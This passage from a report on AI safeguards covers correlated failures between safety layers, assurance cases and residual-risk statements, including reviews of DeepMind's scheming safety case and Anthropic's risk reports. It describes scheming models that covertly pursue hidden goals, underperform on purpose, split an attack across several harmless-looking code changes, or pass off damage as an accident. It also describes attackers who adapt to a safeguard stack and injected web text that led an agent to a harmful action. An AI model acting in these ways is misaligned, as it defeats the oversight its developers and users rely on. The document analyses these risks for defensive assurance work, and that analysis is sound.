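The 47% is the share of requests that succeeded against all six safeguards in separate tests, so it already accounts for overlap. Multiplying the six success rates would have given about 14%, which is much too low, partly because each rate includes refusals by the same underlying model. The six safeguards together did better than the best one alone, but by less than half of the predicted improvement. The separate tests were also too optimistic when the same six safeguards were used around a second model, predicting that about 1% of requests would get through when about 6% did.

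Separate tests can mislead in this way because an attacker facing the whole stack can adapt to the combination. The safeguards also affect each other. Two of the six change the instructions or the request that the model receives, so the layers no longer work under the conditions in which they were separately tested. Safeguards for coding agents interact similarly. For example, the warning that Claude Code's input classifier adds to a prompt changes what the agent's model reads and may change what it proposes.

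Interactions between safeguards also affected harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, the model refused 60 of 100 harmless requests in at least one test. With all seven combined, it refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused in any of the separate tests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested whether the safeguards caused the shared failures. When they ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard, successes in different runs had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had failures that were distinguishably more correlated than that. Most of the apparent overlap came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, as the Eckhardt and Lee model would suggest.

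The results also depended on the attacker. The best safeguard let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another, even though the second used about a thirtieth as many attempts. The experiment used small, old models and single exchanges, so these percentages are weak evidence about current coding agents. The gap between testing safeguards separately and testing them together is more likely to appear in current agents too, because it comes from interactions that can occur in any stack.

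### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

The language models in a safeguard stack can share weaknesses because of how developers trained them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques (methods for making a model's behaviour safe) against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. These include models that pretend to share human goals, models that collude, and sudden jumps in ability.

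Three of the techniques would add little overhead to current training: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judged the first vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and the other two vulnerable to the same five plus collusion. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations. More encouragingly, debate between AI systems and direct changes to a model's internal representations had largely different weaknesses, although nobody has shown that the two work well together.

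Dung and Mai illustrate how much independence matters with an example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

Their classification, which they call exploratory, rests on argument rather than measurement. We cannot infer how often two techniques fail together from the fact that they share a possible cause of failure, so nobody can derive a value of ρ from their table. A shared cause is still a reason to suspect that ρ is high when a company protects an agent with a judging model from the same family.

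To test for this, Ghanem suggests that the company measure how often the judging model misses harmful actions that the company's agent proposes, and how often it misses those from an unrelated source. If the model misses 20% of the first and 10% of the second, the ratio is 2, and the agent tends to make the kinds of mistake that the judging model overlooks. Human-written tests would then understate the miss rate in use. Ghanem presents the broader claim, that AI systems which write, defend and test software fail together, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

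### Correlated layers still help

An engineer could reply that all this is a poor reason to remove a layer. A second layer reduces misses whenever it stops anything that the first lets through, and Alotaibi and Ahmed make the same point. Take the example agent's 100 harmful proposals a month:

| Protection | Misses a month | Misses a year |
|---|---|---|
| One layer that stops 90% | 10 | 120 |
| Two such layers, with the correlation of Yang's two judging models (0.43) | about 5 | about 58 |
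| Two such layers that fail independently | 1 | 12 |

The correlated second layer prevents about 62 harmful actions a year, which may easily justify its cost. But a company that multiplied the layers' miss rates would promise its customers 12 misses a year, when the actual number would be nearly five times as high.

False alarms also add up across layers. If each layer wrongly stops 2% of 4,900 harmless actions a month, one layer interrupts legitimate work 98 times and two layers interrupt it up to 196 times. Overlap helps here, because two layers that wrongly stop the same actions cause fewer interruptions in total.

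Even independent layers leave a noticeable risk over 100 attempts. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) gives the probability of at least one success in N independent attempts against n independent defences, each with miss rate p, as 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. For two layers that each miss 10% of attempts, the joint miss rate is 1%, and the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. If the joint miss rate is instead 4.9%, the probability is more than 99%. Lohn also finds that a few extra defences can offset an enormous increase in attacks, but this result assumes that the defences are independent.

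Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded that using diverse versions of a program can be expected to improve reliability, but that it is hard to establish by how much. Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family, but the certification of those aircraft did not rely on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777, partly because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between engineers that helps prevent mistakes in the requirements. A company that has tested two safeguards only separately can take the Airbus approach by using both and claiming only the miss rate of the better one, provided that either can block an action and neither interferes with the other.

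### What the company could claim

To claim more, the example company has to test the two layers together. It can use the 600 harmful actions from its December trial, in which the stack as a whole stopped every one. The strongest defensible version of "two layers that each stop 90% together stop 99%" would then be something like this:

> From 1 to 21 December, we tested the rule layer and the judging model of release 4.2 on the same 600 harmful actions, each of which would have deleted or disclosed company data. Tested separately, each layer stopped 540 (90%). Connected as they are in the product, the two stopped 591 (98.5%). Of the other nine, the rules allowed two without sending them to the judging model, and the judging model approved seven. The sandbox stopped all nine. We counted an action as stopped only if a layer blocked it, not if it asked a human to decide. According to our records,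 the December version of the judging model gave every verdict. If harmful actions in real use resemble these, and if missing one action did not make missing another more likely, we have 95% confidence that the two layers together stop more than 97%. At 97%, about three harmful actions a month would get past both and depend on the sandbox. We based this figure on tests of the connected layers, not on multiplying their separate miss rates, and we do not claim that they fail independently. The figure does not apply to an attacker who adapts to our safeguards, to other kinds of harmful action, or to any other version of either layer.

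## How an assurance case joins evidence to a claim

A clean test run, a proof about the policy engine and a joint miss rate each support a narrow statement, but none shows that the example agent is safe to deploy. To show that, the company needs an assurance case (called a safety case when the claim is about safety) that brings all its evidence together so other people can check it for mistakes.

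### From Toulmin to diagrams

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of an everyday argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He wanted an account that fitted reasoning in law courts and laboratories, where conclusions are rarely certain, better than formal logic did. The example company's test result has all six of his parts:

- The **claim** is that the safeguards miss fewer than 1 in 200 harmful actions.
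- The **data** are 600 tests without a miss.
- The **warrant** is the rule that allows the step from data to claim: a clean run of 600 independent, realistic tests is good evidence of a miss rate below 0.5%.
- The **backing** is the reason to accept the warrant. At a miss rate of 0.5%, a clean run would happen only about 5% of the time.
- The **qualifier** is "with 95% confidence".
- The **rebuttal** is a circumstance that would defeat the claim even if the data are correct, such as real harmful actions being unlike the tests.

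People usually state the claim and the data but not the warrant, which is where many bad arguments about safeguards go wrong. For example, anyone who multiplies two miss rates is relying on an unstated warrant that the misses are independent.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. At first engineers wrote them as ordinary prose, and readers could come away with different ideas of what the argument was. According to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), engineers developed diagrams to solve this problem. The two main notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), and their elements correspond roughly to Toulmin's:

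| Toulmin | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal (a rectangle) | Claim |
| Data | Solution (a circle) | Evidence |
| Warrant | Strategy (a parallelogram), sometimes with a justification | Argument, sometimes with a side claim |
| Rebuttal | None among the core symbols | Defeater, in recent versions |

The shapes come from *SmartGSN* (2024). GSN also has symbols for context and assumptions, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes a mark that an author can put on any element that still lacks support. The mark is useful because a gap is easier to notice in a diagram than in a long document.

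*PLACIDUS* (2024) has a small GSN example that would have helped VIPER's customers. The top goal is that a system has a certain property, and the evidence comes from model checking, in which a computer searches every state of a model for violations. The strategy divides the top goal into four subgoals: the model represents the real system, the formal specification captures the intended property, the search found no violation, and the checking method is sound. The search result supports only the third, and the example leaves the first undeveloped.

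### Stricter rules in Assurance 2.0

A tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument, so *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed stricter rules for what goes into the diagram, using the CAE notation.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. In many existing assurance cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. Making a step deductive usually requires an extra claim, called a side claim. If a company argues that its agent is safe because it has dealt with hazards A, B and C, the side claim is that no other hazards matter, and this needs its own evidence. When an author cannot yet fill the gap, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest inserting a placeholder side claim to mark it, so that readers can see the step is unfinished.

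They also limit authors to five kinds of step, called blocks:

- **Concretion** gives a vague term an exact meaning, for example by defining "safe".
- **Decomposition** divides a claim into claims about parts.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent, such as a test copy of a network.
- **Calculation** works out one value from others.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim directly to a test report or other record.

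Evidence has to do more than fit the claim. It should also be less likely if the claim is false. One measure of this, due to the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Kaur's attack team would fail 90% of the time against a safe system and 10% of the time against an unsafe one, so a failed attack scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Evidence that is equally likely whether the system is safe or unsafe scores 0. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements instead of numbers, but even a rough judgement can expose a badly worded claim. In one of their examples, the evidence is that a system "passed N tests". Nearly any system will eventually do that if nobody counts its failures, so they change the claim to N successes in a row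 and no other failures.

A defeater can undermine an argument in two ways. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence does not support the claim, for instance that it came from an earlier version of the system. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that "can safely fly in current wind conditions", unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up.

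Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and "no credible doubts remain that would change the conclusion". Small doubts may remain, as long as somebody has examined and accepted them. The standard is weakened by letting the case's authors decide which doubts are credible, but it is still much better than asking whether the case looks convincing.

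### A small case for the example agent

Suppose the board will decide in January whether the example agent may go into regular use. "Safe to deploy" is too vague to argue for, so the company first makes the claim more precise, a step called concretion. The top claim becomes that release 4.2, with rule file 17 and the December version of the judging model, has less than a 1% chance of causing more than $1 million in losses from 1 February to 30 April by deleting or disclosing company data. The agent will work in private repositories without production passwords.

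The company supports this with four smaller claims and a side claim:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Every route by which the agent could delete or disclose data passes through the safeguards | The published list of routes and the test of each one |
| 2. The agent will propose at most 300 harmful actions in the three months | The reviewers' sample of its work in December |
| 3. The safeguards miss at most 1 in 200 harmful actions | 600 tests without a miss |
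| 4. No missed action will cost more than $200,000 | An inventory of the data within reach, and a drill in which staff restored deleted files from backups |
| Side claim: one miss does not make another more likely, and only missed actions cause losses | The reviewers' analysis of how the safeguards fail |

If all five claims are true, the top claim follows by calculation. Five harmful actions would cost at most $1 million, so losses can exceed that amount only if at least six get through. With 300 harmful actions and a miss rate of 0.5%, the chance of six or more misses is about 0.4%, which is below 1%.

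The reviewers then look for defeaters, and find two.

Their first defeater is an undercutting one. The backup drill used a small repository, and the company's largest is 40 times the size, so the drill is weak evidence of how long a serious loss would last. The company answers the defeater by repeating the drill on the largest repository, which staff restore in five hours. The objection stays in the case with its answer, so the next reviewer doesn't have to raise it again.

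The second is a rebutting defeater. When the company told an attack team what the safeguards had blocked, the team got a harmful action through in 3 of 20 attempts. Anyone who can put text on a web page that the agent reads could try the same. An attacker who finds one method that works can also use it six times, which contradicts the side claim as well as claim 3. The company can object that real attackers would get less feedback than its team did, but it doesn't know how much less, or how many attackers will try.

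### When a defeater has no answer

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three ways to respond to a defeater. Authors can defeat it, change the system or the case to reduce its effect, or accept it as a residual doubt. If the doubt is significant and none of this works, the case has failed to establish its top claim. Authors sometimes do none of these things. The paper examines a published case that relied on monitoring to detect every new kind of cyberattack within a day. The case's authors noted a defeater but did not say how they would handle it.

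The example company should not accept the second defeater as a residual doubt, because success in 3 of 20 attempts could easily change the conclusion. The argument would be sound if the company excluded attackers from the top claim. But the agent reads web pages all day, so the board would be using a case about one setting to approve the agent for another.

Changing the system is more promising. The company could stop the agent from reading any text from outside, including web pages, customers' messages and the documentation in other people's software packages. That makes the agent less useful, and it creates a new configuration, release 4.3, so the tests have to be repeated. Suppose the results are as good as before. An attacker would now need an employee's account, and the reviewers point out that someone with such an account could delete the same data without the agent's help. The doubt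 remains, but it hardly bears on whether to deploy the agent. The company could then replace "the agent is safe to deploy" with:

> We estimate a less than 1% chance that release 4.3 of our coding agent will cause more than $1 million in losses by deleting or disclosing company data from 1 March to 31 May. This estimate applies when the agent runs in our private repositories with rule file 17 and the December version of the judging model, and has no production passwords or access to text from outside the company. We publish the argument, the evidence, and every objection our reviewers raised, with our answers. We have not ruled out misuse through a stolen employee account, and our head of engineering has accepted that doubt for the reasons given in the case. If we change the model, the rules, the tools or what the agent can read, this claim will not apply until we have revised the case.

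### Objections to the method

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009), called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the work as paperwork. They missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft, and the manufacturer left a large share of the hazards it had listed unresolved. A sceptical reader could have seen that the case was unfinished without using a subtle theory of argument.

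Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having people who knew the aircraft write them, and calling them "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases. The name probably matters less than whether someone is assigned to look for faults in the case.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects more generally that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this, and respond by having people search for defeaters. They also suggest asking a separate team to write a counter-case, which argues that the top claim is false and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

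Resolving defeaters helps only if they are serious. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that some engineers express confidence as the number of defeaters resolved out of the total. A case with two of four resolved can rise to twelve of fourteen if someone adds and resolves ten easy ones, even though the two that matter are still open. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and concluded that defeaters are mostly recorded ad hoc, which makes such padding hard to detect. They propose a standard card for each defeater that records who raised it, why, which version it concerns, what was done about it, and what risk is left.

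Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a whole assurance case. Ten of the methods used Bayesian networks or a related theory of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from all 12 by making small changes to the inventors' own examples.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that deductive steps allow much simpler arithmetic. If the claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of confidence in the claims below it. Without independence, doubt about the top claim is at most the sum of the doubts about those claims. Suppose the example company is 95% sure of each of its five claims. The product is about 77%, and the sum of the doubts is 25%, so it can be at least 75% sure of the top claim either way. To be 95% sure, it would need to be about 99% sure of each. Confidence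 falls further as an argument gets longer, and with 20 claims at 95%, the product is only 36%. But the result is only as reliable as the numbers people put in, and the arithmetic assumes that the argument has no missing step. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore assess whether a case is sound before they assess confidence in it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports their later view that no single measurement can express confidence in a case.

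The hardest objection to answer is that little evidence shows assurance cases make anything safer. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) calls the question inconclusive and cites two reasons from Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli. Regulators mostly require safety cases where accidents are severe but rare, so there is too little data to measure an effect. Industries also produce them in such different ways that they are difficult to compare. Wide use doesn't settle the question, since the RAF Nimrod that crashed in 2006 had a safety case, as did many other military aircraft. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had one in GSN.

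So the case for the method is more modest: writing out an argument exposes gaps that people can then fix, and at least this effect can be observed directly.

### DeepMind's scheming case under review

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers do not share. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness here means some knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. DeepMind then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of both. DeepMind therefore did not have to show that the model has good intentions, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

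*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an assessment by six outsiders. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft. Bloomfield co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent trial of Assurance 2.0, but readers can check most of its findings against DeepMind's paper.

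The reviewers praised the clear structure, the thoughtful tests and the decision to publish them. They found the case unusually open about what it depended on, compared with most public justifications for deploying a leading model. Their criticisms started with the top claim:

- DeepMind did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own threshold: a loss of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, from one incident.
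- DeepMind did not specify the system. The claim could cover the model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and monitors. The reviewers drew up a plausible system with 11 components, and DeepMind's tests covered one of them.
- The case was for "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- The diagram stated that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. The text argued only about harm through scheming, and the abstract added "almost certainly".

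These omissions affect the argument as well as its wording. A model with little situational awareness may not need any if its instructions describe its surroundings. A series of harmless-looking steps can conceal an attack even if the model is not especially good at stealth. Tests of the model alone would not reveal either possibility.

The reviewers also thought the tests were weaker than their number suggested. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness turned on the same thing, whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file. Of the five stealth tests, they considered two really informative. The results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly at these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked abilities that would matter in use. A model might also have underperformed on purpose, and DeepMind had no evidence that it hadn't. (The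 two reviewers who did the formal weighing of evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful", which is a fair warning about that part of Assurance 2.0.)

#### The two counter-examples

DeepMind's requirement of top human-level stealth depends on the claim that employees under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled saboteurs.

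They offered two counter-examples in which one accepted change to an important system was enough to cause serious damage, without any need for stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK economy an estimated sum of up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

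CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, while a scheming model has to find a damaging change and get it accepted on purpose, but that difference doesn't make the claim true as DeepMind worded it. A model that submitted a change like CrowdStrike's could also pass it off as a mistake after the damage was done.

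#### DeepMind's side

DeepMind had already named ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list. It had pointed out that a model may act faster than its overseers, that companies may find it cheaper to oversee AI less closely than they oversee people, that its tests might be too narrow, and that it had few human results for comparison. It considered these doubts important but expected the case to hold for the near future. It had written elsewhere that society, not DeepMind, should decide the threshold for "severe harm".

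That last position has some merit, since a company should not set everyone's tolerance for disaster. But DeepMind could still have stated the threshold it used. The reviewers' complaint about the ten acknowledged defeaters also seems right. DeepMind neither answered them nor properly accepted them, since it didn't estimate the risks they left or explain why it found those risks acceptable.

How much this matters depends on what the case was for. The reviewers judged it as support for a decision to deploy, but could not establish whether DeepMind had used it that way. The model's documentation cites it, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The case was useful as research because it gave critics something definite to criticise, but it was incomplete as the basis for a decision. The reviewers attribute this more to the state of the field than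 to any failing peculiar to DeepMind.

### A fictional company's case

Stephen Barrett, who had also led the review, and his colleagues tried to build on DeepMind's case in their August 2026 draft for RobotCorp, the fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent. They treated DeepMind's argument as a component, much as a car maker might rely on a brake supplier's safety case. They found that it didn't transfer. It depended on DeepMind's own oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model, and its threshold for severe harm was far above the $10 million loss that RobotCorp could tolerate.

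They therefore built a new argument. It divides the permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 equally between harm involving human malice and harm without it, then divides the second half equally between mistakes by the agent and scheming. Scheming gets 1 in 40,000. Only that branch is developed in any detail, and it has three supports:

1. The agent lacks the ability to scheme (DeepMind's argument).
2. Physical limits on the robots prevent injury even if the code is bad.
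3. Checks on the agent's code catch harmful changes before they reach a product.

The third support is a set of controls that don't require a reviewer to outwit the agent. It replaces an assumption that human oversight works as well on AI as on people. Barrett and colleagues withdrew that assumption because no measurement could have shown it to be wrong. Under the new controls, for example, every change must trace back to an approved request, and software examines the agent's changes together in case the agent has spread an attack across several of them. Reviewers first see each change without the agent's explanation.

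Scheming could do harm through the robots' code or through RobotCorp's other systems, such as its finance software. The draft assigns the full allowance of 1 in 40,000 to the first route, which leaves nothing for the second. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet divided the allowance between the two.

They list 18 defeaters, of which one is superseded and 17 are unresolved. Eleven of the 17 concern the inability argument, which they intend to remove. The other six would remain:

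| Open defeater | Severity in the draft |
|---|---|
| The agent may act faster than oversight can respond | High |
| The controls may share a way of failing | High |
| Using the agent may change how employees behave, in ways nobody can foresee | High |
| No established practice shows how well the analysis of combined changes should work | Moderate |
| Nobody has derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
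| Staff in teams barred from using the agent may use it undetected | Moderate |

According to the draft, neither more evidence nor a better argument could resolve the third. Evidence for the new code checks does not exist yet either and is marked "to be gathered".

Barrett and colleagues therefore changed the decision RobotCorp had to make, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for the controls and evidence that a later decision would need. This is a sensible use of a case that cannot yet support its top claim. It is also risky, because a manager who has funded a safety case for a year will want it to succeed.

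Barrett and colleagues point out that a coding agent, unlike the Nimrod, can help produce the evidence about itself, for instance by writing the tests its code must pass. They give such evidence no weight until something the agent did not influence has confirmed it. They also want the safety case kept out of the agent's reach, though in the draft this is so far only a policy, with no mechanism to enforce it.

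### Do frontier AI cases depart from established practice?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system is retired. They identify hazards first, then remove or reduce them, and record how in the case. Researchers working on frontier AI often start instead with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and firing birds into it is only one of the checks.

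AI researchers recommend safety cases on the grounds that such cases have worked in nuclear power and aviation. If the AI version leaves out what those industries do, their experience is no longer a reason to trust it, and a company may end up with what safety engineers call "paper safety".

The researchers they criticise have considered some of this. One group says that its framework is for deployment decisions and could be adapted to training. Another discusses the design stage and lists the choice of notation and top claim among the open problems. There is also a practical difficulty, which Feakins and colleagues partly concede: AI has no settled standards from which to derive safety requirements, and many quantitative methods may not suit systems this uncertain. Developers often have to test a model to find out what a change in its training did, whereas an engine designer can calculate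 the effect of a thicker blade.

Another critic, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate OpenAI's July incident, thinks safety cases are the wrong method to borrow. He argues that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, which answers his objection only if companies write proper safety cases.

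Feakins and colleagues are largely right on the narrow question. The review of DeepMind's case independently found the same gaps, including the missing hazard analysis and the reliance on tests of a finished product. But Feakins and colleagues have not shown that closing those gaps would make AI safer, and their co-author Habli is one of the two researchers who explained why the evidence for safety cases in general is inconclusive. The paper's worked example is also a sketch. Its top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but it examines only two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. A full case would also need to claim that no other hazard could be catastrophic.

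To resolve this disagreement in practice, the example company should make its case depend as much as possible on the parts that people designed, which are its rule layer, sandbox and approval process. For those, it can follow the older practice almost unchanged by listing the hazards before writing the rules, recording why each rule exists, and revising the case whenever the design changes. It has little evidence about the model except tests, because it did not train the model and cannot document how anyone else did.

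## What a statement of residual risk should contain

Suppose the board accepts the case for release 4.3 and lets programmers use the agent from 1 March. Some harmful actions will still get past the safeguards. The owner tells customers that "the residual risk is low". Far more people will read that sentence than the case behind it, but customers can't learn from it what might happen, how likely that is, or who decided that the risk was low enough.

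### Risk, doubt and hazards nobody has identified

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writing safety standards, defines residual risk as the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) explains that risk in the guide combines the probability of harm with its severity, and that safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable. What counts as tolerable depends on society's current values, so a system with a low risk can still be unsafe. Few people would tolerate a 1% chance that an agent publishes a hospital's patient records, but most programmers would put up with losing a scratch file every week.

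Residual doubt is doubt about whether the risk estimate is right, and it can be much larger than the risk. In the company's case, the chance of losing more than $1 million is about 0.4% if all five claims are true, but the company's doubts about those claims, at 5% each, add up to 25%. The case includes no estimate of the losses if a claim is false, so it establishes only that this chance is at most about 25.4%. The real figure is probably far lower, because many errors would hardly matter, such as 310 harmful proposals instead of 300. Still, the company can't report 0.4% as though it had no doubts.

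This sum accounts for unidentified hazards only through the company's 5% doubt about the side claim that only missed actions cause losses. That 5% is a guess, because the company cannot count hazards it has not thought of.

### Who may accept the risk

A 1974 law requires British employers to protect their staff and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts interpret this phrase using *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), under which an employer may leave a risk in place only if the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction. Engineers call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The employer first judges whether it has met the standard, but if prosecuted, it has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The regulator also publishes rough limits, treating a yearly risk of death above 1 in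 1,000 as intolerable for almost any worker, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public.

The ALARP rule covers health and safety, not lost data, but it addresses whether a risk could reasonably be reduced further, which calling the risk "low" does not. If a week's work on the judging model would halve the remaining misses, a company that followed ALARP would have to do the work, however low the risk already was.

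A named senior official, the authorising official, decides whether a US federal computer system may operate and accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. Under NIST's framework, this official can delegate the preparatory work but not the decision. The signed document states the conditions of use and either an end date or a schedule for review, and it can list events that force an earlier review.

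Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes that judgment, so the provider decides in the first instance. This duty does not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They add that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and an ordinary coding agent probably won't be.

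The duties that do apply in late 2026 fall on developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Under the code, the developer sets its own criteria for accepting each risk, with a safety margin, and releases the model only if the model meets them. It also reports to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator sees the criteria. The example company buys its model from someone else, so it has no such duty unless it modifies the model substantially.

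### Anthropic's "very low"

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the "remaining absolute risk", meaning the risk left after Anthropic's protections. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects part of the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already impose similar risks.

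Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) claimed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show whether this was true, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

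METR examined this claim in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, for these reasons among others:

- The lowest answer employees could choose was "<50% chance", so even 16 such answers would be compatible with a probability anywhere from 0% to 50%.
- Five employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misread the threshold or had since become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. One of them never answered the actual question.
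- The survey's wording invited low answers. It labelled the crucial question with abilities that "we don't expect to see".
- A model might speed up research enormously while people still choose its direction, and Anthropic had ruled out only full automation.

METR agreed with the rating because of other evidence, namely its own tests and the model's months of public use without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anyone who read only that METR agreed would miss this. By the time METR (2026) published its review on 8 May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, that neither the claim nor the review covered.

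A rating of "very low" can also stay the same while the risk rises. Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April it rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview very low "but higher than for previous models", and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 makes nearly the same comparison with earlier Sonnet models. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another system card, for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. If each rating had come with a probability, readers could have worked out which one was wrong.

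### The August report

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July. It raised the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This category covers harm that a model causes by acting against its developers' intentions.

According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misbehaviour it knows about does little catastrophic harm, that severe misbehaviour it doesn't know about is unlikely, and that its protections would probably stop much of the harm. These claims would support a risk rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was also less confident in its assessment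 of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, because the company's most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

Raising a risk rating because of doubt is sensible, but readers cannot tell from a one-word rating whether the danger grew or the evidence weakened. That distinction determines whether the remedy is better safeguards or better tests.

The rating covers intentional harm by a model, not careless code or honest mistakes. Thezvi objects that most of what went wrong at OpenAI in July was incidental to the agents' aims, and that Anthropic had failed to notice its own models breaking into real systems during tests. He also finds it odd that the report doesn't list cyberattacks among its main threats. The trust could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not.

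The report also disclosed a safeguard failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on about 133 million contractor conversations. The February report came out during that period. If a statement of residual risk includes the assumption that "the classifiers run on all traffic", the developer can assign someone to check it.

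### OpenAI's statement about Astra

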